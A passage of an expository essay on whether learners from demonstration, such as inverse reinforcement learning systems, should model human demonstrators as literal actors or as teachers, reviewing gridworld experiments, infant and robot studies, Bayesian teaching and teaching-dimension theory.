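# Literal and pedagogic models of human demonstrators: should a learner assume it is being taught?

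## Do people act differently when they are teaching?

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill, a goal or a preference by watching someone act. Children and some machines learn this way. In computer science the best-known version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome to represent what the person wants. Any such inference depends on an assumption about why the person acted that way. A literal demonstrator acts to reach the goal without considering what an onlooker will conclude. A pedagogic demonstrator chooses actions partly or wholly for what a learner will infer from them. IRL methods usually assume a literal demonstrator, which would be harmless if people acted the same way when teaching as when only pursuing the goal.

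*Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists exaggerating and slowing down some actions among the marks of a demonstration, along with making sure that the learner is watching, although everyday experience suggests that people do not act differently when they are teaching. The list doesn't show how much teaching changes behaviour, or whether the changes carry information that a learner could use. To find out, researchers need to compare people who do a task with others who demonstrate it, using a task that they know the most efficient way to do.

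### Three goals on a grid

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in two online experiments in *Showing versus Doing*. The team presented the work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 and posted it to a preprint server ten years later. Both experiments used gridworlds, which are boards of square tiles where a player moves one step at a time and a computer can work out the best route exactly.

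For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. Everyone first searched the board for a reward at one of three possible goals. The researchers then told the "Do" group where the reward was on each round and gave them a bonus for reaching it. They told the "Show" group to show their partner where the reward was, and each person's bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner, who would see their moves, did on the task.

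Every route ended at the goal, so a partner who watched to the end could learn its location from any of them, but some routes revealed it sooner. One goal, marked &, lay up and to the right. If a player went right first and then up, several of the moves fitted another goal, in the lower right corner, equally well. Going up first removed that ambiguity sooner. Ho and colleagues modelled a teacher who picks the path that best distinguishes the true goal from the others, and the model predicted that people who were showing the goal to a partner would favour going up first.

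People who were told to show entered & and another goal, %, more often from the side that the model marked as informative. Out of three trials per goal, the Show group did so 1.82 times on average and the Do group 1.05 times (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001). That is a clear difference for 59 people, but the Show group still took the less informative way in on roughly four trials in ten. This figure is approximate because the printed trial list contains & only twice, which is inconsistent with a score out of three. Both groups played the same sequence, so an error there could not produce the difference between them.

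The model predicted no difference for the lower right goal, but Show participants more often took a swerving path, with more than one change of direction (0.83 trials on average against 0.26, p = .03). Ho and colleagues tested this only after noticing it in the plotted paths, so the result is tentative. They guess that people swerved to signal that they were heading "directly" for the goal, since a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal that a grid allows.

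### The coloured-tile task

Knowing where a reward lies helps on only one board. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if a learner only has to repeat the same activity, the best way to teach it is to do it and let the learner copy. Doing and showing should differ more when the learner must apply what they learned to a new situation, and the second experiment of 2016 created such a case.

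The board had white tiles, which were always safe, a yellow goal worth 10 points, and tiles in orange, purple and cyan. Each of those three colours could be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), with no hint from the colour itself, which makes eight possible reward functions. Sixty people took part, and after two exclusions 29 remained in each of the two conditions, Do and Show. All of them first completed eight pairs of practice rounds as learners. In each pair, they found out by trial and error which colours were dangerous, then used that knowledge on a new board without feedback. Participants in both conditions then read which colours were safe and played for points. Those in the Show condition also knew that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points and would then play on a different board. That person's winnings would count towards the demonstrator's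 bonus.

Do participants took efficient routes to the goal, while Show participants wandered across several safe colours when one would have been enough, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth over the boundary between two safe colours. Ho and colleagues measured each habit. The variety of coloured tiles, measured as the entropy of the visits (higher when a player spreads them more evenly over the colours), averaged 0.50 in Show and 0.39 in Do. After first touching a coloured tile, Show participants spent 87% of their visits on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for Do participants. The largest difference was in looping, with Show participants returning to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average and Do participants 0.10 times. All three differences were significant at p < .01. The t value printed for looping (2.82) is only about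 half of what the printed means and standard errors imply, so one of those figures must be wrong, but the difference is significant either way.

The two groups won about the same total reward (p = .80), so the people who were showing did not, on the whole, sacrifice points to do it. They hardly needed to, because a detour over safe tiles took extra time but lost no points. The task shows that people will teach through their actions when this requires almost no sacrifice, but it doesn't test whether they would when the sacrifice is large.

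Demonstrations meant to teach can help even a learner that does not know it is being taught. Ho and colleagues gave the human paths to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that adjusts a numerical weight for each tile colour until the observed path is as probable as possible. The algorithm is a literal learner, meaning that it treats every path as an attempt to collect reward. It still recovered weights closer to the true ones from Show paths than from Do paths, and the same was true of paths generated from the researchers' two models. Do paths are less informative because an efficient walk to the goal reveals very little about, for example, a purple tile that is not on the way.

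### Could it be mere randomness?

A simpler explanation would be that people play less carefully, or explore more, when they hear that a stranger will watch them, and that their meandering paths touch more colours by accident. Moving at random would also raise both entropy and revisits.

A fair test of the sceptic's explanation lets the literal model fit the paths as well as it can. The model has a noise setting: at low noise the player nearly always takes the best step, and at high noise the steps are close to random. In the 2016 analysis, Ho and colleagues fitted this setting separately for each reward function and condition. For Do paths the best-fitting value was almost always the lowest, 0.02. For Show paths it rose to between 0.08 and 0.30 in four of the eight reward functions, because a literal model can account for some detours only as noise. Even so, it fitted the Show paths worse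 than the pedagogic model did. The comparison favoured the pedagogic model, which had four adjustable settings to the literal model's one, because extra settings improve a model's fit whether or not it is correct.

Two later analyses of the same data addressed that objection. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) built a new model in which the demonstrator gains from points and from each increase in the learner's belief in the truth. Without the gain from the learner's belief, it becomes a model of plain doing, so a likelihood-ratio test can show whether including that gain significantly improves the fit. It did for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show condition. In the Do condition it did for only one, and one false positive in eight tests at the 5% level would not be surprising.

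In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted both models to each participant separately and compared them using the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The pedagogic model has three more parameters per person, so the statistic would average about 3 by chance even if they captured nothing real. Among Do participants it averaged 3.47, and the test did not reject the literal model for the group (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = .15). Among Show participants it averaged 13.50, and the test rejected the literal model (χ²(87) = 391.60, p < 10⁻³⁹). The researchers then shuffled the condition labels 10,000 times and never got a gap between the groups as large as the real one. Added noise cannot explain this pattern, because the literal model could already fit any level of noise. The pedagogic model fitted better because it assumes that people favour steps that would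 change a watcher's beliefs in the right direction.

This is good evidence, but the 2016, 2018 and 2020 papers all analyse the paths of the same 58 people in the coloured-tile task, so their agreement does not count as replication.

### Paying to be understood

The 2020 paper also contains a new experiment, in which showing meant giving up points. Ho and colleagues recruited 80 people, 39 for Do and 41 for Show. Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could throw the player over the next tile. Strong jumpers moved the player two steps three times out of four, and weak ones did so one time in four. Everyone knew which kind they had in each round. Show participants also knew that a partner would watch and then judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that they would win or lose 50 points depending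 on the partner's answer. Each person played eight layouts twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones.

The design depends on what the demonstrator thinks the observer can do. If the observer only keeps statistics, the demonstrator should jump often, to make the frequencies visible, and should jump where there is no red tile to land on, because a safe jump yields the same statistic as a dangerous one. If the observer infers intentions, the choice to jump at a red tile is informative before the marker lands, and remains so even if the jump fails. The attempt loses 2.5 points on average with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones, so a sensible player who tries it presumably expects to clear the tile. A risky jump is therefore worth the expected loss only to a demonstrator who counts on being understood as someone who has expectations and wants to avoid losing points.

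In simulations by Ho and colleagues, both kinds of teacher jumped more than a player who was simply doing the task, but only the teacher who planned for a watcher who would infer its intentions took more risky jumps. People behaved like that teacher. The Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (both p < .0001). The second figure matters more because simply jumping more often would not raise the share of jumps that were risky.

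Some people may have chosen risky jumps because they are eye-catching, without considering what a watcher would infer from them. The model comparison was also less clear-cut than in the coloured-tile task. Here the pedagogic model beat the literal one in the Do condition as well (χ²(117) = 174.27, p < .0001), although by far less than in Show (χ²(123) = 1328.24). In a shuffling test, again no random relabelling matched the gap between the conditions. Either some people show a little without being told to, or the pedagogic model's additional settings fitted some quirk of how people play this game. The first possibility is more interesting for a learner, because it would mean that one person's behaviour can be partly literal and partly pedagogic, so demonstrators could not simply be sorted into two groups.

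### What paid strangers on a grid can establish

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. The two groups faced the same boards and knew the same facts, so the instructions and incentives must have caused the difference in their moves. Because the board was small, the researchers could list the reward functions and compute the efficient route for each. This let them tell an informative detour from a clumsy one, which no one can do for an everyday task like tying a shoelace.

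This control also made teaching unusually easy. Everyone in the coloured-tile task had just spent eight rounds as a learner in the same game, so they knew exactly what the partner would be unsure of: three colours, each safe or dangerous. An expert who learned the basics twenty years ago has no such reminder. There was only one kind of thing to teach, and it was named in the instruction. The demonstrators never met the partner, could not see whether the partner was confused, and got no second attempt. The bonus rewarded them for following the instruction, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from a wish to be understood and how much from the money.

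The experiments establish what people do when they are told to show, but not how often people teach without being asked, for example in front of a robot or while a company records their work. This is a larger gap for anyone who wants to interpret real human data. Nobody mentioned an audience in the Do condition, but a known audience may be the most common case outside the laboratory.

### Infants, instruments and robots

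Studies of physical action fill some of these gaps, and the oldest of them concern parents. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a research review, describes a study by Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) in which mothers demonstrated five novel objects either to their own infant or to another adult. With infants, the mothers came closer and showed more enthusiasm. Researchers call this style "motionese", by analogy with the sing-song speech adults use with babies. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration*, which draws on two decades of such work, reports that infant-directed actions also differ from adult-directed ones in the size and speed of the movements, the number of repetitions, how often the toy changes hands and how long the parent displays the effect of an action. These mothers had no bonus to earn and knew their infants well.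 However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching, because both groups of mothers were demonstrating and the difference was in the pupil. A parent may be livelier with a baby out of affection or to hold its attention.

Repetition can help separate teaching from liveliness, since a teacher should repeat what needs repeating. In *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009), 39 mothers demonstrated six objects to infants aged 6 to 8 or 11 to 13 months. Three objects required a series of actions to reach a striking result, while the other three could be acted on in any order. Mothers were more likely to repeat whole series of actions when the series was needed to reach a result. This selectivity resembles the loops over safe tiles, and liveliness alone does not explain it well.

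Skilled adults exaggerate too. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked pianists to play a piece either to perform it for an audience or to teach novices one technique, which was articulation (smooth or detached notes) or dynamics (loud or soft). The comparison is demanding because a concert performance is already expressive and meant for listeners. The pianists still made specific exaggerations when they taught, so an audience alone does not explain them.

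People exaggerate their movements for reasons other than teaching, which makes it harder for a learner to recognise a teacher by exaggeration. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018), in *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?*, recorded people's movements as they played simple melodies on a virtual xylophone alone, for a learner who was watching, or together with a partner. People made larger movements both when demonstrating and when playing with a partner than when playing alone. One cue was specific to coordination, as players adjusted the speed of particular movements according to whether their partner knew the melody. The study found no movement cue that was unique to teaching.

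McEllin's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, which includes the xylophone study, places the result in a wider pattern of people giving up some efficiency to make their movements easier to interpret. The thesis cites an experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle at the same moment, and only the leader knew whether to take the top or the bottom. The leader reached higher and opened the hand wider than the follower did, although neither person was learning a skill. A detour in a gridworld with one marker and one possible message can hardly be anything but teaching, but an exaggerated body movement can just as well be meant to help a partner coordinate.

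Exaggeration also doesn't prove that the demonstrator is reasoning about beliefs. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* describes long-tailed macaques that floss their teeth with strands of hair. With an infant nearby, mothers paused more, repeated the movement more often and continued each bout for longer, while the total time they spent using the strand stayed about the same. This closely resembles motionese, but the mothers may not intend to inform anyone, since some simpler response to an infant's presence might produce the same pauses. The Show group's risky jumps are stronger evidence of reasoning about beliefs than slowing and repeating are, because it is hard to see why a demonstrator would take those risks without some idea of how the jumps would look to a thinking observer.

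People teaching a robot adapt their demonstrations both to what they are teaching and to the robot. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, people showed a robot actions with objects. The manner of the movement mattered for some objects, and only the result mattered for others. First demonstrations lasted 9.81 seconds on average when manner mattered and 6.58 seconds when it did not, and the movements in the manner group were also faster, rounder and wider in range. Part of the difference may come from the actions themselves, since a movement with a prescribed manner may take longer to perform. The study also found that the robot's feedback changed how people demonstrated, an effect with no equivalent in the gridworlds. A machine that learns from a person in the room therefore partly shapes the demonstrations it receives, and a fixed assumption about the demonstrator may become outdated after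 a few lessons.

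## How do rational models describe a teacher's choices?

The pedagogic models in the gridworld studies grew out of an earlier theory about choosing examples. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) treats teaching as two linked problems. The teacher, who knows which hypothesis is true, must choose data that will lead the learner to it. The learner must infer which hypothesis the teacher had in mind, knowing that the teacher chose the data to be helpful. The account is "rational" because it describes what an ideal reasoner would do, which psychologists can then compare with what people do.

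### Choosing what to show

The theory, often called Bayesian teaching, gives the teacher this rule for choosing data d when hypothesis h is true:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

The teacher considers every piece of data that fits the truth, works out how strongly each would make the learner believe the truth, and favours the data that produce the strongest belief. The exponent α sets the strength of this preference. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the data that fit. At α = 1 the teacher picks each option with probability proportional to the belief it would produce, and as α grows towards infinity the teacher always picks the best option.

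Ho and colleagues illustrated the rule in 2016 with the concept "even numbers". The lists {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit it, and someone drawing even numbers at random, with replacement, would be equally likely to produce either. Suppose the learner is deciding between "even numbers up to 202", which is correct, and "only the number 2". There are 101 even numbers up to 202, so three random draws would produce {2, 2, 2} about once in a million tries under the first hypothesis and every time under the second. A learner who sees that list will therefore almost rule out the correct hypothesis. The list {2, 18, 202} rules out "only the number 2", so even a teacher with α = 1 will almost never choose {2, 2, 2} over it.

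### Grass and pavement

The learner can also reason about the teacher's rule for choosing what to demonstrate, which starts a recursion. For example, a newcomer to a park might think it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. The newcomer watches someone cross the park, either on the grass or on a pavement that is just as short. If the grass is forbidden, this person always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal demonstrator takes each route half the time.

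A literal learner who sees the person on the grass knows that the rules allow it. Seeing the person on the pavement is less conclusive, because this has probability 1/2 if the rules allow grass and 1 if they forbid it. The learner's belief that the rules allow grass therefore falls from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

Suppose the demonstrator is a teacher with α = 1, in a park where the rules allow walking on the grass. Walking on the grass would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and taking the pavement would give 1/3. The teacher chooses in proportion to those numbers and so walks on the grass 3/4 of the time. If a learner who expects this sees the teacher take the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed drops from 1/3 to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5, because a teacher would probably have used the grass if the rules allowed it. A teacher who anticipates that learner uses the grass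 5/6 of the time, which lowers the next learner's belief after seeing pavement to 1/7.

| Recursion level | Teacher's chance of walking on the grass, if the rules allow it | Learner's belief that the rules allow it, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/9 |

The belief approaches zero slowly and doesn't fall below 1% until level 49. It falls much faster with a higher α. With α = 2, it is 1/11 at level 1 and 1/123 at level 2. Because a higher level and a higher α both lower the belief, it is hard to tell depth of reasoning from strength of preference. For example, someone who walks on the grass five times out of six could be a level-2 teacher with α = 1 or a level-1 teacher with α of about 1.46.

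Shafto and colleagues define the ideal teacher and learner by the point where further rounds of reasoning about each other change nothing. There can be several such points. For example, if two signals fit two hypotheses equally well, either pairing of signals with hypotheses is stable. The starting distribution determines which solution the recursion reaches, so even a fully pedagogic model depends on some assumption about what a person would do if they were not teaching.

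### Do people choose examples this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the theory with three games and fixed α at 1 throughout, so they could not tune it to the results. In the first game, 18 students saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on two points to help a learner locate it, while a computer marked each point as inside or outside. Two opposite corners determine a rectangle, and a point just beyond the edge rules out larger ones. After a correction for the area of each region, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were near the edge.

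Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Learners in a control group, who picked their own points to ask about, did not. The control is imperfect because the two groups saw different points and were also told different things about them.

The second game removed that problem. 28 students looked at 27 cards showing lines of various lengths and chose three to teach someone how the lengths were distributed. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, a mix that random draws would produce about 18% of the time. Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged whether new lines belonged to the same category. The researchers varied whether a teacher or chance had selected the cards, and separately varied what participants were told about the selection. Those told that a teacher had chosen the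 cards accepted a narrower range of lengths (F(1,80) = 10.70, p < .005). This makes sense if a teacher would have shown the extremes, and it shows that beliefs about the demonstrator change what people learn from the same kind of evidence.

In the third game, thirty students saw arrows showing the causal links among three variables. They chose two interventions, each of which switched one variable on, to teach a learner those links. For example, if two variables each cause the third, the model favours switching on each cause once. The students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97 for the three structures tested. Each structure had only six possible pairs of interventions, which made a high correlation easier to reach than with dozens, but the model had no setting adjusted to fit the students' choices.

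The best examples depend on what could confuse the learner. Points near the boundary help when the category is a rectangle with sharp boundaries, but Avrahami and colleagues found in 1997 that people teaching categories of hard-to-distinguish shapes avoided the boundary. When Shafto and colleagues gave the model's learner blurry perception, the model also favoured examples away from the boundary. One rule covers both cases, which is a strength, but a researcher who chooses the learner's perception and hypotheses after seeing the data could make the rule fit many different results.

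### When the recursion settles

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) studies when this mutual reasoning converges and when it succeeds. The paper's framework, cooperative inference, starts from a table with a row for each possible piece of data and a column for each hypothesis. Dividing each row by its total gives the learner's beliefs, and dividing each column by its total gives the teacher's choices. With α = 1 and no initial preference among hypotheses or data, the recursion consists of repeating these two steps, a procedure known as Sinkhorn iteration.

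Yang and colleagues defined a cooperative index to measure success. It is the probability that the learner recovers the right hypothesis, averaged over hypotheses, once the recursion has converged. Calculated at each level of the park example, this probability is 2/3 for the literal pair, 4/5 at level 1 and 6/7 at level 2, and it approaches 1 as the level increases.

They proved that a square table converges if each hypothesis can be paired with a different piece of data that fits it. The index reaches 1 if and only if there is exactly one way to pair them all. The park has only one such pairing, because "forbidden" can pair only with pavement, which leaves grass for "allowed". Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extended the convergence proof to any rectangular table in which no row or column is entirely zero. That covers any finite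 set of hypotheses and demonstrations. Convergence does not guarantee good teaching, and perfect teaching is impossible when there are fewer possible demonstrations than hypotheses.

We can also infer little from convergence about how the teacher copes with noise. If a literal walker strays onto forbidden grass one time in twenty, grass is possible under both rules. This creates a second pairing, and the index settles at about 0.70 instead of 1, compared with 0.63 for the literal pair. With one stray walk in a hundred, it settles at about 0.83. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they applied the index to curve fitting. Of the three kinds of error they tried, only the one with a strict limit on its size allowed perfect communication at every signal strength. This matters for models of action because they usually assume Boltzmann behaviour, in which better actions are exponentially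 more likely but no action has probability zero.

In the noisy park, once the recursion settles, a teacher who wants to convey that the rules forbid walking on the grass still walks on it about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for the literal walker. A teacher with α = 1 chooses each option in proportion to how strongly it leads the learner to believe the true rules, so the teacher sometimes chooses misleading options. The rule for choosing also ignores the demonstrator's ordinary reasons for keeping off forbidden grass. A larger α reduces the first problem, but the second requires a model in which teachers care about the task as well as the learner.

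### Planning what the observer will believe

In 2016, Ho and colleagues applied the rule for examples to whole paths, with reward functions as the hypotheses. The cost of a path entered only indirectly, through limits on its length and on how improbable it could be for a literal walker. Their 2018 model instead has the demonstrator plan each step while keeping track of two things, the position on the board and the observer's current beliefs. Ho and colleagues gave each step this reward:

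showing reward = task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the truth after the step − belief before it)

The constant κ sets how many points a gain in the observer's understanding is worth. With κ = 10, raising the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 4 points, enough to justify stepping on a dangerous tile and losing 2 points.

This reward can make detours worthwhile. If purple is safe, crossing a purple tile off the efficient route can be worth it, because the gain in the observer's belief makes up for the lost time. If purple is dangerous, the demonstrator can show this by visibly walking around a purple tile where a shortcut would cross it.

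Loops are harder to explain. A second crossing adds evidence for an observer who assumes that each step depends only on the tile where the walker is standing, because such an observer treats every step as fresh evidence. Suppose a literal walker next to a purple tile steps onto it with probability 0.30 if purple is safe and 0.05 if it is dangerous. Each step onto the tile then multiplies the odds in favour of "safe" by six. Starting from even odds, the observer's belief that purple is safe rises to 0.86 after one crossing, 0.97 after two and 0.995 after three, provided that the steps back are about equally likely either way. With κ = 10, those crossings are worth 3.6, 1.2 and 0.2 points. The demonstrator keeps looping until the next gain no longer justifies the delay.

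A planner that tracked only its position could not deliberately loop twice and then leave, because it would face the same situation each time it returned to a tile. The model of Ho and colleagues includes the observer's beliefs in the situation, so the second visit differs from the first. This lets the model produce repetition in a particular order, which random wandering would not.

The mechanism needs an observer who expects mistakes. An observer who expected flawless play would find a loop almost impossible under any reward function and would learn little from it. Ho and colleagues set the literal walker's noise at 0.08 in their simulations, but the showing demonstrator assumes that the observer expects noise of 3.0. They chose these values to make the simulated paths resemble human ones. The simulations therefore show that planning over beliefs can produce loops, but they aren't independent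 evidence that people imagine an observer who expects so much noise.

### Words and legible movements

Research on language uses the same recursion. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025) summarises rational speech act theory, in which a speaker compares possible utterances and picks the most informative one, and the listener works backwards from that choice to the meaning. Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who reports eating "some of the pizza". The sentence is true even if the friend ate it all, but the listener infers that some is left, because the friend could have said "all", which would have been clearer. "Some" corresponds to pavement and "all" to grass. If both words are equally easy to say and both states are equally likely, the probability that the friend ate everything falls through the same sequence of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7.

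Words get their literal meaning from convention, whereas an action gets its literal meaning from the goal that would normally explain it. Ho and colleagues therefore start the recursion with an actor who is only trying to achieve a goal. Shafto and colleagues add that teaching usually conveys something general, while models of language have concentrated on how speakers refer to particular things.

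If the inference is about deliberate choices, it should work without words. Bohn and Frank tested this with adults online. A cartoon animal stood between two tables, one holding toys A and B and the other holding only another A. It turned to the table with two toys and asked for one by a made-up name. An animal that wanted A could have turned to the other table, so B is the better guess. The 57 participants chose B 80% of the time. They did so 81% of the time when the animal only looked and 77% when it turned and pointed without speaking. On-screen text always told participants that the animal wanted a toy, so they never had to infer the request from gesture alone.

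A second experiment tested whether participants considered what the animal knew. They chose B 67% of the time when the animal could see both tables, but only 51% of the time, about chance, when a barrier blocked its view of the table with the single toy. Looking towards a table is informative only if the animal could have looked elsewhere, and the same reasoning applies to the walk on the pavement.

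A similar idea in robotics is legible motion, a term Dragan and colleagues used in 2013 for movement that lets an observer quickly work out a robot's goal. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups might swing away from the other early on, even though a straighter movement would be more efficient. The up-then-right route in the first gridworld experiment is legible in the same way. But legibility concerns the goal of the current movement, whereas the coloured-tile demonstrators had to convey a rule that the learner would apply on another board.

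### What the teacher has to know and compute

All these calculations make the strong assumption that the teacher has an accurate picture of the learner, including which hypotheses the learner is considering. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 all end in 2 or 8, so they would not rule out that pattern for a learner who had thought of it. In the park, a newcomer might wonder whether only staff may walk on the grass. If the demonstrator is a member of staff, walking on the grass rules out a general ban but fits "everyone may" and "only staff may" equally well, however many times the demonstration is repeated.

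Wang and colleagues offer a partial reply by proving that cooperative inference is stable when the teacher's and learner's starting tables differ slightly. This helps when the two disagree about how probable a demonstration is, but not with the staff-only rule, because the teacher's table has no column for it.

Shafto and colleagues defend a moderate α for a related reason. A teacher who always picks the best example for an imagined learner may do badly with the real one, so it is safer to spread choices over several good examples. But when the teacher has imagined the learner correctly, spreading choices means sometimes picking a less informative example. In the original park, the teacher with α = 1 takes the pavement a quarter of the time, although walking on the grass would settle the question.

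A teacher who can see how the learner responds can do better. If the newcomer still hesitates at the edge of the grass, the teacher can suspect an overlooked hypothesis and ask another visitor to cross. Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) have modelled how teachers use feedback from learners to improve their teaching. The learner may also be uncertain about the teacher. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate α from the examples and so judge how helpful the teacher is. Ho and colleagues describe a learner who is unsure whether the demonstrator means to teach, and a demonstrator who takes that doubt into account. These additions make the models more realistic, but each one requires the teacher or the learner to track another set of beliefs.

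Even the coloured-tile task, with its eight reward functions, requires a lot of computation. A planner that recorded the observer's belief in each function only to the nearest tenth would have to consider 19,448 combinations of beliefs for every tile on the board. A fourth colour would raise that to more than three million. Ho and colleagues kept their calculations manageable by approximating the beliefs and leaving out those an observer was unlikely to reach.

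Like Shafto and colleagues, they respond to the objection that nobody could do all this mentally by saying that the models describe the problem people solve and what a good solution looks like. They don't claim that people go through the recursion. This is a fair defence of a psychological theory, but it doesn't help an engineer whose program has to run the calculation.

In the rectangle teaching game, students who had taught first showed all three effects that the model predicted for learners, while students who only learned showed two. In the causal game, those who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, and those who only learned showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used and draw on those memories instead of working everything out from scratch.

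People may also reason through only a few levels. Ho and colleagues argue that recursive models achieve most of their predictive power within a few levels. In the park example, the first level of teaching raises the learner's average chance of being right by 13 percentage points, the second by 6 and the third by 3, so going further might not be worth the effort.

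## How few examples does a perfect teacher need?

A Bayesian teacher raises the learner's belief in the truth by degrees. Algorithmic teaching theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, is stricter and requires the teacher to leave the learner with exactly one possibility, using as few examples as possible. The teacher wants to convey a concept, which is a rule that labels every item as positive or negative. Each example is one item with its correct label. The learner starts with a list of possible concepts, called the concept class, and crosses out every concept that an example contradicts.

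### Two points for a cut-off

In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) illustrate how a teacher can help a learner find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the cut-off are positive, and numbers below it are negative. A learner that sees random numbers with their labels knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive. With n random numbers, neighbours are about 1/n apart, so locating the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. If the learner can choose which numbers to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval with each question and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, a negative just below it and a positive just above it, no more than 0.001 apart.

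For a precision of one millionth, the learner would need about a million random examples or 20 questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples. Two are enough because every label is correct. If one were wrong, the learner would have no third example to reveal the mistake.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report that became a journal article in 1995, defined a general measure of this kind. A teaching set for a concept is a set of examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept:

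TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of min { |S| : c is the only concept in C that fits S }

For cut-offs among the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the teaching dimension is 2, because the numbers on either side of the cut-off identify it exactly. The definition assumes only that the learner drops any concept the examples contradict. This learner is literal because it draws the same conclusion from an example whether a teacher chose it or it appeared by chance. The teacher in the definition always picks a smallest set of examples that identifies the concept, but Yang and colleagues have extended the measure to probabilistic teachers.

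### Learning that there is nothing to find

Because a literal learner is cautious, even a perfect teacher may have to show it a great many examples. Suppose that 100 kinds of mushroom grow on an island and that at most one of them is poisonous. The class has 101 concepts: "nothing is poisonous" and "only kind i is poisonous" for each of the 100 kinds. To teach "only kind 37", the teacher needs one positive example, kind 37. To teach "nothing", the teacher must show all 100 kinds, because after 99 harmless ones the learner still cannot rule out that the last is poisonous.

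The teaching dimension is therefore 100. This is the highest possible value for 101 concepts, because a teacher never needs more than one example to rule out each wrong concept. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing one particular concept (here, "nothing") lowers its teaching dimension to 1.

The recursive teaching dimension, which Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) set out in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, also removes concepts, but it starts with the easiest. On the island, these are the 100 "only kind i" concepts, each of which needs one example. Once they are gone, the teacher compares the remaining concepts only with one another. "Nothing" is now alone, so its teaching set is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage:

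RTD = max(1, 0) = 1

Removing the easy concepts represents an inference the learner makes about the teacher. If one kind were poisonous, a helpful teacher would have pointed to it, so when a lesson ends without a poisonous example, the learner concludes that nothing is poisonous. In a variant called subset teaching, the teacher shows one harmless mushroom, and the learner reaches the same conclusion because the teacher would not have chosen a harmless mushroom to teach any other concept.

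The same reasoning helps with less artificial rules. Zilles and colleagues consider rules that fix some on-off features and ignore the rest. Suppose a lamp has four switches and lights only when switch 1 is off and switch 2 is on. The teacher shows the lamp lit at off-on-off-off and at off-on-on-on. These examples also fit the rules "switch 1 off", "switch 2 on" and "always lit", so a literal learner needs two more examples, with the lamp dark, to rule them out. A learner that expects help can stop after the first two, because a teacher would also have varied switch 1 or 2 if it did not matter.

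The recursion gives this result if the teacher starts by removing the rules that fix the fewest switches. Among the rules that fix at least two switches, only the correct one fits both examples. Zilles and colleagues proved that two examples are enough for every rule of this kind, however many switches there are. A literal learner would have to see every setting to be sure a lamp never lights, or 16 examples for four switches and 1,024 for ten.

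### When nobody chose the examples

These savings depend on someone having chosen the examples to be helpful. Suppose a walker on the island tests 10 kinds of mushroom at random and finds them all harmless. A pedagogic learner, which assumes that it is being taught, would take this for a complete lesson and become certain that nothing is poisonous. But if one kind is poisonous, 10 random kinds will miss it 90% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that none is. A learner that began with even odds and knew the selection was random would raise its belief that nothing is poisonous only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The pedagogic learner's certainty therefore comes almost entirely from assuming that a teacher chose the examples to be helpful.

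How much the mistake matters depends on the task. If kind 37 is the poisonous one, the learner that believes nothing is poisonous still labels 99 of the 100 kinds correctly. That would be an excellent score on most tests, but the one error could poison someone who eats kind 37. The literal learner avoids this mistake by staying undecided until it has seen every kind or found the poisonous one.

### A preference shared in advance

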